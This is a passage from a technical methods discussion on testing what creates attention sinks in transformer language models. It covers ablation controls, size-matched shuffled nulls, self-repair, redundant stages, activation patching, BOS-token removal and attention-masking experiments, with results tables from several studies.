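Training experiments support this caution. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo 1B, which they treat as super weights, and accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.65% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. Training the 4,096 largest gave 26.3%, but training 4,096 randomly chosen positions in the down-projections raised accuracy to 64.18%. Individual weights that the model can't do without may therefore be a poor place to adjust its behaviour, probably because the surrounding weights depend on their current values.

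Similar caution applies to restoring a single weight after compression. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* describes fine-tuning that restored Llama 2 7B's super weight to within 0.0001 of its original value. The paper concludes that restoring this weight is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the layer's activations. Compression had also altered many other weights, and correcting one could not make up for those changes. The evidence that restoring the weight is necessary looks weaker than the evidence that it is not sufficient, because a layer without any super weight gave qualitatively the same restoration results.

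## Control runs and the ways the test misleads

Zeroing the MLP output of block 0 at the BOS token removed the attention sinks in Llama 3 8B. That would be weak evidence about block 0's role if zeroing had broken the model, or if any disturbance of that size at the first token would also remove the sinks. Sinks may also survive the removal of a block that normally creates them, because other components can produce them too. A few extra runs can test each of these possibilities.

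### General damage

A badly damaged model can lose its attention sinks along with other abilities. When this happens, language-modelling loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rises sharply as the sink rate falls. A rise in loss doesn't prove that general damage removed the sinks, because losing the sinks may itself make prediction worse. A better comparison is a run with about the same loss in which a different component is missing.

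Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, made this comparison for attention heads. A model with 51 million parameters learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text, and four heads in block 0 appeared to be responsible for the recall. Xu zeroed those four, then other heads in the same block, and measured both recall and ordinary language modelling.

| Heads zeroed in block 0 | Recall accuracy | Language-modelling loss |
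|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| The four candidates | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| A random set | 83.1% | 1.754 |
| All 16 | 12.9% | 3.963 |

Zeroing the four candidates raised the loss by almost the same amount as zeroing the four other heads, but only zeroing the candidates reduced recall, so general damage can't explain the drop. Removing the whole block, a less careful test shown in the last row, also destroys recall, but it damages the model so much that the result would be weak evidence about recall in particular.

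The equivalent controls for sinks are to zero the MLP output of several other blocks at the first token, one block at a time, and then to zero the candidate MLP's output at a few later tokens instead. If these runs raise the loss less than the real ablation does, one can add random noise to the later tokens' vectors until the loss matches. If the sinks remain under this noise, general damage to the model is unlikely to explain why the real ablation removed them. If they disappear, the result is inconclusive, because the noise also changes the later tokens' queries. The loss should exclude the prediction at the first token, which the real ablation changes directly.

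A single control run can mislead. Xu also tested induction, the ability to continue a pair of tokens that appeared earlier, in three models with about a billion active parameters. The control removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary run | Without the induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
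| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The evidence is clear only for Pythia 1B. In OLMoE, removing random heads did nearly three quarters as much damage as removing the induction heads, which Xu attributes to the many similar heads in those layers. In OLMo, the control changed accuracy more than removing the induction heads did, but in the opposite direction. The test had 2,000 sequences, so 1% accuracy is only 20 correct answers.

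Random draws can also differ widely. In a test on Pythia 1B that removed a larger set of heads, the first random draw raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, with a mean of 8.02%, and Xu found no consistent mechanism behind the increase. Xu recommends at least five draws whenever a control has a large effect or an unexpected sign.

### Positions that are fragile to any disturbance

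Zeroing other blocks is a poor control in one respect, because middle blocks add so little to the first token's vector that removing their output barely changes it. The attention sinks would remain even if any large change to that vector could remove them. The control needs to change the vector by as much as zeroing the early block does.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, designed one for image classifiers. MambaVision combines attention with Mamba, a type of layer that processes a sequence step by step. They used mean ablation. Replacing a sublayer's output $x$ with its average $\bar x$ over a set of images is the same as adding a perturbation:

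$$\Delta = \bar x - x$$

Their control, the size-matched null, leaves $x$ in place and adds $\Pi\Delta$, where $\Pi$ puts the channels of $\Delta$ in a random but fixed order. Shuffling the entries of a vector doesn't change its norm, so the disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place. It no longer has any relation to what the block computed. For each block $b$, the content effect is the difference in accuracy between the null and the real ablation, in percentage points:

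$$C_b = 100\times\mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{null}}(i)-\mathbf{1}_{\text{real}}(i)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(i)$ is 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and the null value is an average over ten shuffles. A positive $C_b$ means losing the block's real output harms classification more than an unrelated disturbance of the same size does.

Kousar and Zia ran this comparison on 50,000 images. In MambaVision-T, the smallest of three sizes, removing the first attention block of one stage did the most damage, causing a drop of 1.13 points. The shuffled disturbance at the same place caused a drop of 1.29 points. In an ordinary ablation study, this block would have looked like the model's most important, but most of the damage apparently came from where the disturbance entered and how large it was.

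Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. This interval falls within ±0.10 points, the range for "no difference" that was set after a pilot but before the main runs. The same test found content effects in two models that use only attention. In DeiT-Small, the real ablation of one layer lowered the score by 4.2 points more than its null did. The largest such gap in Swin-T was 1.0 point.

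Those last two figures are for single blocks, so they aren't directly comparable with an average over 12. The averages for the attention-only models are small too, because positive and negative effects cancel. MambaVision-T also suffers much less from losing any block, which leaves less room for a content effect. To allow for this, Kousar and Zia divided the typical content effect by the typical damage:

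$$R_{\text{content}}^2 = \frac{\text{sum of } \left[C_b^2-v_b\right]_+ \text{ over all blocks}}{\text{sum of } d_b^2 \text{ over all blocks}}$$

where $d_b$ is the accuracy lost when block $b$ is missing, $v_b$ corrects for sampling noise, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ counts negative values as 0. If $R_{\text{content}}$ is 0, the nulls reproduce all the damage, and if it is 1, the content effects are as large as the damage.

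| Model | Mean damage per block (points) | Average content effect (points) | Largest positive content effect (points) | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | 4.22 | 0.91 |

MambaVision-T is about the same as Swin-T relative to the damage, and DeiT-Small is the exception. So the study doesn't show that MambaVision's blocks are unusually interchangeable. More usefully, it shows that the same ablation can measure mostly content in one model and mostly fragility in another, and that the ablation alone isn't enough to tell which one it is measuring.

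All of these results come from experiments that used mean ablation on vision models and measured classification accuracy, so they are not direct evidence about language models, zero ablation or attention patterns.

### A size-matched null for attention sinks

The method can be adapted to attention sinks. Nobody seems to have published such a run, so the control described next is a proposal.

Let $m$ be the MLP output that the real ablation removes from the first token. The perturbation has to come from zero ablation, so $\Delta=-m$. With a BOS token, mean ablation gives $\Delta=0$ and there is nothing to shuffle. Two different controls are then possible, and each keeps a different quantity fixed:

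$$\text{shuffled disturbance:}\quad x_0^{(\ell+1)} = x_0^{(\ell)}+a_0^{(\ell)}+m-\Pi m$$

$$\text{shuffled copy:}\quad x_0^{(\ell+1)} = x_0^{(\ell)}+a_0^{(\ell)}+\Pi m$$

The shuffled disturbance, which follows Kousar and Zia's design, keeps the real output $m$ and adds an unrelated change of norm $\lVert m\rVert$. This tests whether any disturbance of that size destroys the sinks. The shuffled copy replaces $m$ with a vector of the same norm but a different direction, which tests whether any long vector can sustain the sinks. Replacing $m$ this way is a larger change than zeroing it. When the large entries land in new channels, $m$ and $\Pi m$ are almost perpendicular, so the distance between them is about $\sqrt2\,\lVert m\rVert$, compared with $\lVert m\rVert$ for zeroing.

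The four-channel example shows how much the two can differ. The MLP adds $(99,0,0,0)$ to the first of 20 tokens, and the shuffle moves the value in the first channel to the second channel.

| Run | First token's vector | Size of the change | Norm | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (100, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Zero | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 99 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled disturbance | (100, −98, 1, 1) | 99 | 140 | 0.94 |
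| Shuffled copy | (1, 100, 1, 1) | 140 | 100 | 0.007 |

Zeroing the MLP's output destroys the sink, but adding a shuffled copy to that output, an equally large and unrelated change, leaves the sink almost intact, so the effect of zeroing is specific to the MLP's output. Replacing the output with the shuffled copy again leaves a long vector but no sink. In a real model, adding the shuffled copy would probably weaken the sinks a little, because it makes the first token's vector about $\sqrt2$ times as long, and RMSNorm then shrinks the original direction's contribution by about 29%.

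Suppose that zeroing has eliminated the sinks. The two controls can then turn out in four ways:

| Shuffled disturbance | Shuffled copy | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks remain | Sinks disappear | The sinks need the direction of this output |
| Sinks remain | Sinks remain | The sinks need a long vector, but many directions will do |
| Sinks disappear | Sinks disappear | The sinks are fragile to any large change, so the zero result isn't specific |
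| Sinks disappear | Sinks remain | Hard to explain, so the code needs checking |

The first outcome seems most likely, because later heads normally receive the sparse, nearly constant vector that Sun and colleagues described in 2026. A shuffled copy would be just as sparse, but its large entries would be in other channels, so those heads would compute different keys.

A content effect for sinks follows directly, with $R$ as the sink rate:

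$$C_{\text{sink}} = R_{\text{shuffled disturbance}} - R_{\text{zero}}$$

If the sink rate is 0.90 with the shuffled disturbance and 0 with zeroing, $C_{\text{sink}}$ is 0.90. A value near 0 would mean the MLP's particular output made no difference.

Shuffling can itself disrupt the model by putting very large values into channels that are normally small. In the first attention layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled null lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. This problem could be severe for massive activations, which are extreme outliers. A useful check is to repeat both controls with a random vector of the same norm spread evenly over all channels. If sinks survive the random vector but not the shuffling, the outliers are probably the cause.

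Kousar and Zia dealt with this by randomly flipping the sign of each channel of $\Delta$, which keeps large values where they were. This works poorly for sinks because the null removes the MLP's value in channels where the sign stays the same, exactly as zeroing does, and doubles it in the others. Llama 2 7B has only two very large entries, so a quarter of random draws would remove both and another quarter would double both. The average over draws would mix the real ablation with runs in which the sinks are probably intact.

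The test needs several shuffles, just as it needs several random sets of heads, because the result from a single one can be far from the average. In Swin-T's first block, one shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, while the average over ten was 0.32.

### Self-repair

Controls for damage and fragility matter when the attention sinks disappear. If the sinks remain, the main danger is self-repair, in which later components partly make up for the one that was zeroed out.

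McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that later layers can compensate for an ablated one. They tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts. After they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so measuring only the final score would have underestimated that layer's contribution by more than half. They therefore warn against treating a weak ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant.

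Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for the components that compensate when others are removed. They tested GPT-2 on the same kind of two-name prompts as Li and Janson. Three heads normally supply the right name, which the model prefers by a margin of 2.57. Removing all three changed the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the three together with the eight did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

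To find backups, they measure how much a component's effect grows once the main components are gone. With $S$ as the set of main components and $u$ as a candidate, the score is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's predictions. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model managed 67%. Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, whatever one measures about it singly.

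The backups responded to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in damage, change in output and depth. When they removed these sets, the score ranked the backups correctly only about 40% of the time.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. In their account, some later components oppose an earlier one all the time, and removing the earlier one ends the opposition. They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four language models. Instead of deleting a neuron's signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). They then measured each later component's contribution $E$ to the right answer:

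$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $b$ is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and a negative $\gamma$ means the component opposes the signal. A backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise, while a permanent counterweight would give a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91). Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well.

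They also examined GPT-2 on the two-name task. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights, so the two accounts disagree about the same circuit. This matters in practice because a counterweight is already active in an ordinary run and a dormant backup isn't. On either account, the effect of removing a component can be much smaller than its contribution to the intact model.

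Both papers measure predictions rather than sinks, but self-repair of sinks is plausible. If the large output normally makes the first token's vector 100 times longer, RMSNorm shrinks the vector's ordinary channels to about a hundredth of the size they would otherwise have. Removing that output gives later sublayers an unusual input in which these channels are about 100 times larger, and a later MLP may respond by enlarging the vector itself. Something like this may have happened in Qwen3-4B, where large activations returned after Shi and colleagues removed the MLP of block 6.

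Later layers may repair the effect of an ablation, in which case the norm or sink rate falls just after the ablated block and recovers further on. The test for repair is to compare the output of every later MLP at the first token in the ordinary and ablated runs. If an MLP's output is larger in the ablated run, the next step is to repeat the ablation with that output fixed at its ordinary value. Any sinks that now disappear depended on that MLP to survive the first ablation. When Gong and colleagues used the same check, fixing the backup heads at their ordinary outputs, the preference for the right name fell sharply.

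If sinks remain after one block is zeroed, then, the block may still be what produces them in the ordinary run.

### Redundant stages

Attention sinks can also survive when one block is zeroed out, even if no later block increases its output to compensate, because two blocks each add enough to produce the sinks on their own. This may happen in models like Pythia 410M that build the vector in stages. The control is to zero out both blocks together.

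Kousar and Zia's results show how much removing one block at a time can miss. In MambaVision-T, they removed all six Mamba blocks at once and, in a separate test, all six attention blocks.

| Removed together | Sum of single losses (points) | Real joint loss (points) | Joint loss with shuffled nulls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| Six attention blocks | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.81 |

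Removing all the Mamba blocks together caused 3.7 times the loss of removing each one alone and adding up the results. For the attention blocks, the ratio was 7.0, and across all three model sizes it ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. The null controls also did more damage together than separately, but much less than the real removals, so most of the extra loss from removing whole groups depends on what the blocks compute.

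The evidence was weaker for pairs of blocks. Zeroing two blocks together did significantly more damage than zeroing them separately in only 9 of 66 pairs. In three of the four strongest pairs, shuffled disturbances produced nearly all of the extra damage, so an unexpectedly large joint effect needs its own control.

The nulls in the table apply the same shuffle to every block in a stage of the model. If each block had a different shuffle, disturbances that normally add up would point in unrelated directions, and the null would be too mild. Step-up MLPs enlarge the same few channels, so a joint null for sinks should also apply the same shuffle to all their outputs.

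For two blocks $a$ and $b$, let $D$ be the drop in sink rate after a removal. The interaction is

$$I_{ab} = D_{ab} - D_a - D_b$$

If either block can produce the sinks alone, the single drops are near 0 and the joint drop is large, so $I_{ab}$ is positive. If one block needs the other's output to produce the sinks, removing either block eliminates them. With an initial sink rate of 0.95, all three drops are 0.95 and $I_{ab}$ is −0.95. The difference is easier to interpret than a ratio here because dividing by single drops near 0 can give almost any value.

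### Results tied to one set of texts or one threshold

A real effect can be limited to the kind of input used to measure it. Kousar and Zia repeated their test on distorted images. One Mamba block had almost no content effect on clean images (+0.08 points), a large positive one on noisy images (+4.07) and a negative one on blurred images (−1.11). The block would therefore look unimportant, important or harmful depending on which images were tested.

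For language models, the BOS token is the most obvious thing to vary. Barbero and colleagues found that attention in Gemma 7B became much more evenly spread when they removed it, so an ablation that eliminates sinks when the token is present may have few to eliminate when it is absent. It also makes sense to choose the block using one set of texts and test it on another, ideally of a different kind, such as code if the first set was ordinary prose.

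A single threshold can hide a partial effect. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing one channel of the first token's vector just before the step-up MLP in Llama 3.2 1B eliminated the massive activations, but reduced the average attention to the first token in the next block only from 0.89 to about 0.46. If every head had a score of 0.46, the sink rate would be 100% at a threshold of 0.4 and 0% at 0.5. If half the heads stayed at 0.89 and the rest fell to 0.03, the sink rate would be 50% at both thresholds. The average can't distinguish these cases, so experimenters should also report the sink rate at several thresholds.

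Xu's search for induction heads gave a stable result in OLMoE, where thresholds of 30 and 50 selected the same four heads. In Pythia 1B, lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 and then to 10 increased the number of heads selected from three to six and then eleven, so any statement about the size of that circuit depends on the threshold.

### The minimum set of controls

These runs need no training, and each shuffle costs only one more pass through the model per text. For an MLP whose removal at the first token seems to eliminate the sinks, or seems to leave them intact, the minimum is:

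| Control | What to run | What would cast doubt on the first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Other blocks | Zero the MLP output at the first token in several other blocks, one at a time | Sinks disappear whichever block is chosen |
| Other positions | Zero the candidate MLP's output at several later tokens, one at a time | Sinks on the first token disappear again |
| Size-matched null | Add $-\Pi m$ to the intact output, with about ten shuffles | Sinks disappear as they did with zero |
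| Joint removal | Zero all suspected stages together, then all but one | Sinks survive every single removal but not the joint one |
| Language-modelling loss | Measure it in every run, leaving out the first token's prediction | Equal damage elsewhere also eliminates the sinks |
| Several thresholds | Report the sink rate at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with the average score, on at least two kinds of text | The result holds at only one threshold or on one kind of text |

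## How the test compares with activation patching and other interventions

Zeroing an early MLP output shows what a model does without it, but not whether the same output would create an attention sink at a token that normally has none. Activation patching can test both, because it replaces a component's output with its output on a different input.

### Activation patching in both directions

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs. The first run uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the outputs of the model's components. The second uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in", which they call the corrupted prompt. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's output with the one saved from the clean run. If the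 model answers "Paris", that output was enough to restore the clean answer.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "denoising" to mean inserting an output from the clean run into the corrupted one, and "noising" to mean the reverse.

| Direction | Prompt in the patched run | Source of the inserted output | Informative result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
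| Noising | Clean | Corrupted run | The clean behaviour breaks | The clean output is necessary |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Clean run | The clean behaviour returns | The clean output is sufficient |

To put a number on denoising, Zhang and Nanda divide the change that the patch produces by the whole difference between the clean and corrupted runs. With the sink rate $R$ as the measure, this gives

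$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{patched}}-R_{\text{corrupted}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 1 means the patch restored all the sinks, and 0 means it restored none. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against measures with a cut-off when searching for components, so it makes sense to compute recovery for average attention as well.

Noising a component and restoring it often give different results. If the sinks need both component A and component B, noising either one removes the sinks, but restoring A while B is still corrupted does nothing. If either component is enough alone, as in a model with redundant stages, noising A has no effect because B still works, while restoring either one brings the sinks back. GPT-2 seems closer to the first case. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced its sinks to a learned query bias, the MLP of block 0 and the key projection, and found that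 disrupting any of the three weakens, removes or relocates the sink.

Denoising can also make one component seem responsible for what earlier ones computed. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first block copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next block responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back the answer, because that output already reflects the clean versions of everything before it. Similarly, if the MLP output of block 6 in Qwen3-4B created a sink at a new position, that would show that the output is sufficient, but not that block 6 could have computed it without blocks 0 to 5.

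More recent guidance also recommends testing both directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise (2026)* argues that a successful patch identifies one set of components that can change the behaviour, but that other sets may work equally well. It treats necessity as a separate claim about what would have happened on a given input without the component. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists the choice of corrupted prompt among the pitfalls of patching and recommends trying several sets of prompts.

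That choice can alter attention patterns directly. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt the two-name prompts in GPT-2: swapping one name for the other, and adding random noise to its embedding. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name gave it an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, they did the same with the names' roles reversed. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the outputs of an earlier group of heads then recovered the model's full preference for the right name in the swapped prompts (1.04) but only about half of it in the noisy ones (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps, which keep the model's inputs similar to the text it was trained on.

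### Finding two inputs that differ in their sinks

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. Patching usually keeps the model closer to its normal range, and it traces only what differs between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching can reveal where the model handles the names, but not a component that responds the same way to any political leader.

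This strength becomes an obstacle for attention sinks. Nearly every vocabulary item develops massive activations in first position, so two texts with different opening words will usually both have sinks on the first token. The denominator of the recovery formula is then close to zero. A BOS token makes the problem worse, because the inserted output is identical to the one it replaces. A useful patch needs a pair of texts in which only one has a sink.

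Two positions in the same text can serve as that pair. The first token is a sink and an ordinary later token, say token 7, is not. To test sufficiency, insert the first token's MLP output at token 7:

$$x_7^{(\ell+1)} = x_7^{(\ell)} + a_7^{(\ell)} + m_0^{(\ell)}$$

A necessity test could insert token 7's MLP output at the first token. This design is a suggestion, not a published experiment, but the four-channel example shows what to expect. In that example, the MLP adds $(99,0,0,0)$ to the first of 20 tokens and nothing to the others. The weights below are the last token's.

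| Patch | Attention weight on the first token | Attention weight on token 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| First token's output also inserted at token 7 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Token 7's output inserted at the first token | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The two outputs exchanged | 0.003 | 0.95 |

In the second row, token 7 has become a sink, and the first token's attention weight has halved because the two now share the attention. Anyone who recorded only the first token's attention might conclude that the patch had weakened the sink. In a real model, token 7 would also keep its own embedding and attention output, but a step-up MLP's output is usually large enough to dominate the sum.

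Replacing an ordinary word with a special token gives a pair of texts for patching that differ at only one position. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes (2026)* compares such pairs, using an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. The EOS token was the strongest sink in 88–95% of evaluations of an ordinary model and 71–99% for a model with learned gates in its attention. When the EOS token was not at the start, position 0 was no longer the dominant sink. An experimenter could patch an early MLP's output at the EOS token into the same position in the matching text.

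Repeated tokens don't suit a test of the first token's output, even though changing one word can have a large effect. According to *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, a text made of one word repeated 64 times has a first-token sink rate of 0% in all five models tested. Changing only the second word raises the rate to 79.6% in Llama 2 7B and 80.4% in Llama 3.2 3B.

But the first word is the same in both texts, and so is its vector at every depth. Patching its MLP output from one run to the other therefore changes nothing. The difference must come from the later tokens, which draw attention away from the first one in the fully repeated text, as Gu and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. This pair shows that the first token's early output isn't sufficient for a dominant sink when every other token has a similar output.

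### Removing the BOS token

Changing the input is simpler than patching an output. Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from the inputs of four models that normally start with one, using 1,024 texts of up to 64 tokens. They averaged the sink rate at position 0 over all blocks and over later blocks only, which shows where any drop in the rate occurs.

| Model | All blocks, with BOS | All blocks, without BOS | Block 2 onwards, with BOS | Block 2 onwards, without BOS |
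|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 95.39% | 95.35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.14% | 89.78% | 96.71% | 96.69% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.32% | 79.49% | 91.53% | 90.85% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.45% | 1.87% | 87.91% | 1.92% |

In the Llama models, nearly all the loss is in the first two blocks. For Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the averages as before gives these rates without the BOS token:

$$R_0^{(0)} = 32(0.8940)-31(0.9228)\approx 0.00$$

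$$R_0^{(1)} = 31(0.9228)-30(0.9535)\approx 0.00$$

With the BOS token, the rates were about 37% and 99%. Those two blocks account for about 99% of the drop in the overall average. From block 2 on, the model forms sinks on an ordinary first word almost as reliably as on the BOS token.

*Attention SinkおよびMassive Activationの発生機序の分解* (木谷 (Kiya), 大橋 (Ohashi) and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese paper from the group that wrote *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, helps explain the early difference. The group computed keys for block 0 of Llama 3.2 3B directly from the token embeddings. The BOS token's key had a norm of 26.2, compared with 100.6 for the average embedding's key, but its cosine similarity with the average query was 0.52, compared with 0.01. Multiplying norm by cosine gives about 13.6 for the BOS token and 1.0 for the average token, so the BOS key scores higher despite its smaller norm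 because it is better aligned with the query. No MLP runs before block 0's attention, so an earlier MLP can't be responsible.

Block 1 of Llama 3.1 8B is therefore a good place to measure the effect of a patch. A researcher could run the same text twice, once with the BOS token and once with an ordinary word in its place, which keeps all the positions aligned. They could then insert the BOS token's MLP output from block 0 into the ordinary run at position 0. If the sinks in block 1 appear, that output is sufficient to produce them when the model receives an ordinary word. The patch can't be judged from block 2 onwards, because the sink rates of the two original runs would differ there by only about 0.0004.

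In Mistral 7B the contrast extends through the whole model, so Mistral is better suited to ordinary patching than Llama. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of recent ones. In long training texts, later tokens can't attend to the first one, so the model would have little reason to turn whichever token comes first into an attention sink. They leave a detailed investigation of this explanation for later work.

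Removing the BOS token also slightly improved Mistral's predictions (the loss fell from 2.44 to 2.39) but worsened Llama 3.1 8B's (the loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79).

Peng and colleagues call the BOS token the sole driver of Mistral's sink, which seems a little too strong. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* moved Mistral's BOS token to the sixteenth position and found that the ordinary word now in first position still had a sink rate of 16.8%. Measuring only position 0 may also miss a sink when the BOS token is removed, because Mistral can then have massive activations on the first full stop. A sink there would not count towards the 1.87%.

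Removing the BOS token changes the first token's embedding, and so every output computed from it, in all blocks at once. It can therefore show whether the sinks depend on that particular token, but not which block turns the token into a sink.

### Making a later token into a sink

Unlike later tokens, the first token can attend only to itself. If this restriction creates a sink, imposing it on a later token should create another. Li and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B by masking attention from the token at index 10 to all earlier tokens, leaving the masks for later tokens unchanged. The token at index 10 became a new sink, and the same happened in Llama 3 8B. They present both results as plots and don't give sink rates.

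They then tried to create a sink without touching the mask. Their theory is that averaging many value vectors makes a token's attention output less variable, and that the first token stands out because it escapes this averaging. They therefore exaggerated how far token 10's attention output $o$ departed from the average value vector $\mu$ of its layer:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda(o-\mu)$$

Raising $\lambda$ drew more and more attention to token 10. In the control, multiplying the whole output $o$ by $\lambda$ produced no sink.

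The control is easy to misread. An invented example with two channels shows how the two changes differ. Let $\mu=(1,0)$, $o=(1,\,0.2)$ and $\lambda=30$.

| Attention output | Vector | Norm | Angle from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.2) | 1.02 | 11° |
| Departure from the average × 30 | (1, 6) | 6.1 | 81° |
| Whole output × 30 | (30, 6) | 30.6 | 11° |

Multiplying the whole attention output makes the vector much longer but leaves it pointing almost the same way as the other tokens' outputs. Amplifying only its difference from those outputs changes its direction. The experiment is therefore consistent with the next MLP responding to direction. It doesn't test whether the far larger norm after that MLP attracts attention, because Li and colleagues scaled only the attention output. Peng and colleagues cite the control as evidence that the magnitude of a representation isn't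 the condition for a sink, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* provides the missing numbers for the masking test. The researchers used 100 passages of 64 tokens without a BOS token and made the sixteenth token attend only to itself in every block. In a separate test on the three models that use a BOS token, they swapped that token with the sixteenth. Their sink score averages only over tokens that can attend to the position, so later positions aren't at a disadvantage. The table gives the sink rate of the sixteenth token.

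| Model | Ordinary run, no BOS | BOS token moved there | Attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 43.1% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 63.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | – | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | – | 47.0% |

The restriction also produced massive activations at the sixteenth token in all five models, though they were weaker in Mistral. It created a second sink without removing the first. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's sink rate fell only from 93.1% to 91.6%. The two tokens split the attention, so the sixteenth token's sink rate depends heavily on the threshold. It counts as a sink in 84.0% of heads at a threshold of 0.3, but in only 1.0% at 0.5.

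Restricting the token's attention only in blocks 0 to 2 (layers 1 to 3 in the paper) gave at least 90% of the full effect in every model. Restricting it only in three middle or three late blocks gave almost none. Block 0 alone was nearly enough in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B, but it did little in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B.

In Qwen2 7B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to remove the MLP contributions of blocks 3 and 4 to eliminate compression, but restricting the token only through block 2 still creates most of the new sinks. So unmixed attention in the first three blocks probably prepares the token's vector, and the MLPs in blocks 3 and 4 then enlarge it.

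In the Japanese paper, 木谷 (Kiya) and colleagues studied the same question by blocking all attention to the first token, so that the second token could attend only to itself. In Llama 3.2 3B, doing this in block 0 alone moved the later sinks to the second token, while doing it in block 1 alone did not. In Llama 2 7B, doing it in block 1 alone was enough to move them. The critical step therefore occurs in different blocks even in two Llama models.

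*Let That Sink In* (He and Liu, 2025) weakened an existing sink instead of creating a new one. It halved the sink token's attention score in every layer and found no sink afterward. This result is harder to interpret because the intervention lowers the quantity that the test measures. A head that gave the token a weight of 0.5 would now give it 0.25, which is below the usual threshold, even if nothing else in the model had changed.

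Position encoding is another possible cause. These models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. The token's sink rate fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama 2 7B and from 81.7% to 79.3% in Qwen2 7B. He and Liu report instead that the token with the smallest relative position becomes the sink. They seem to have renumbered several tokens, so their test may have changed more than one key.

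All the masking tests act on attention, before the step-up MLP runs. They show that unmixed attention is enough to start a sink when the rest of the model is intact, but they don't isolate the MLP. They do supply what ordinary patching lacks, though: two runs on the same text in which the same token is a sink in only one. Two further runs would then test the MLP:

1. Repeat the restricted run with the MLP's output at the chosen token set to its value from the ordinary run. If the new sink disappears, it needed the changed output.
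2. Repeat the ordinary run with the MLP's output at that token taken from the restricted run. If a sink appears, the changed output is sufficient even though the token's attention is normal.

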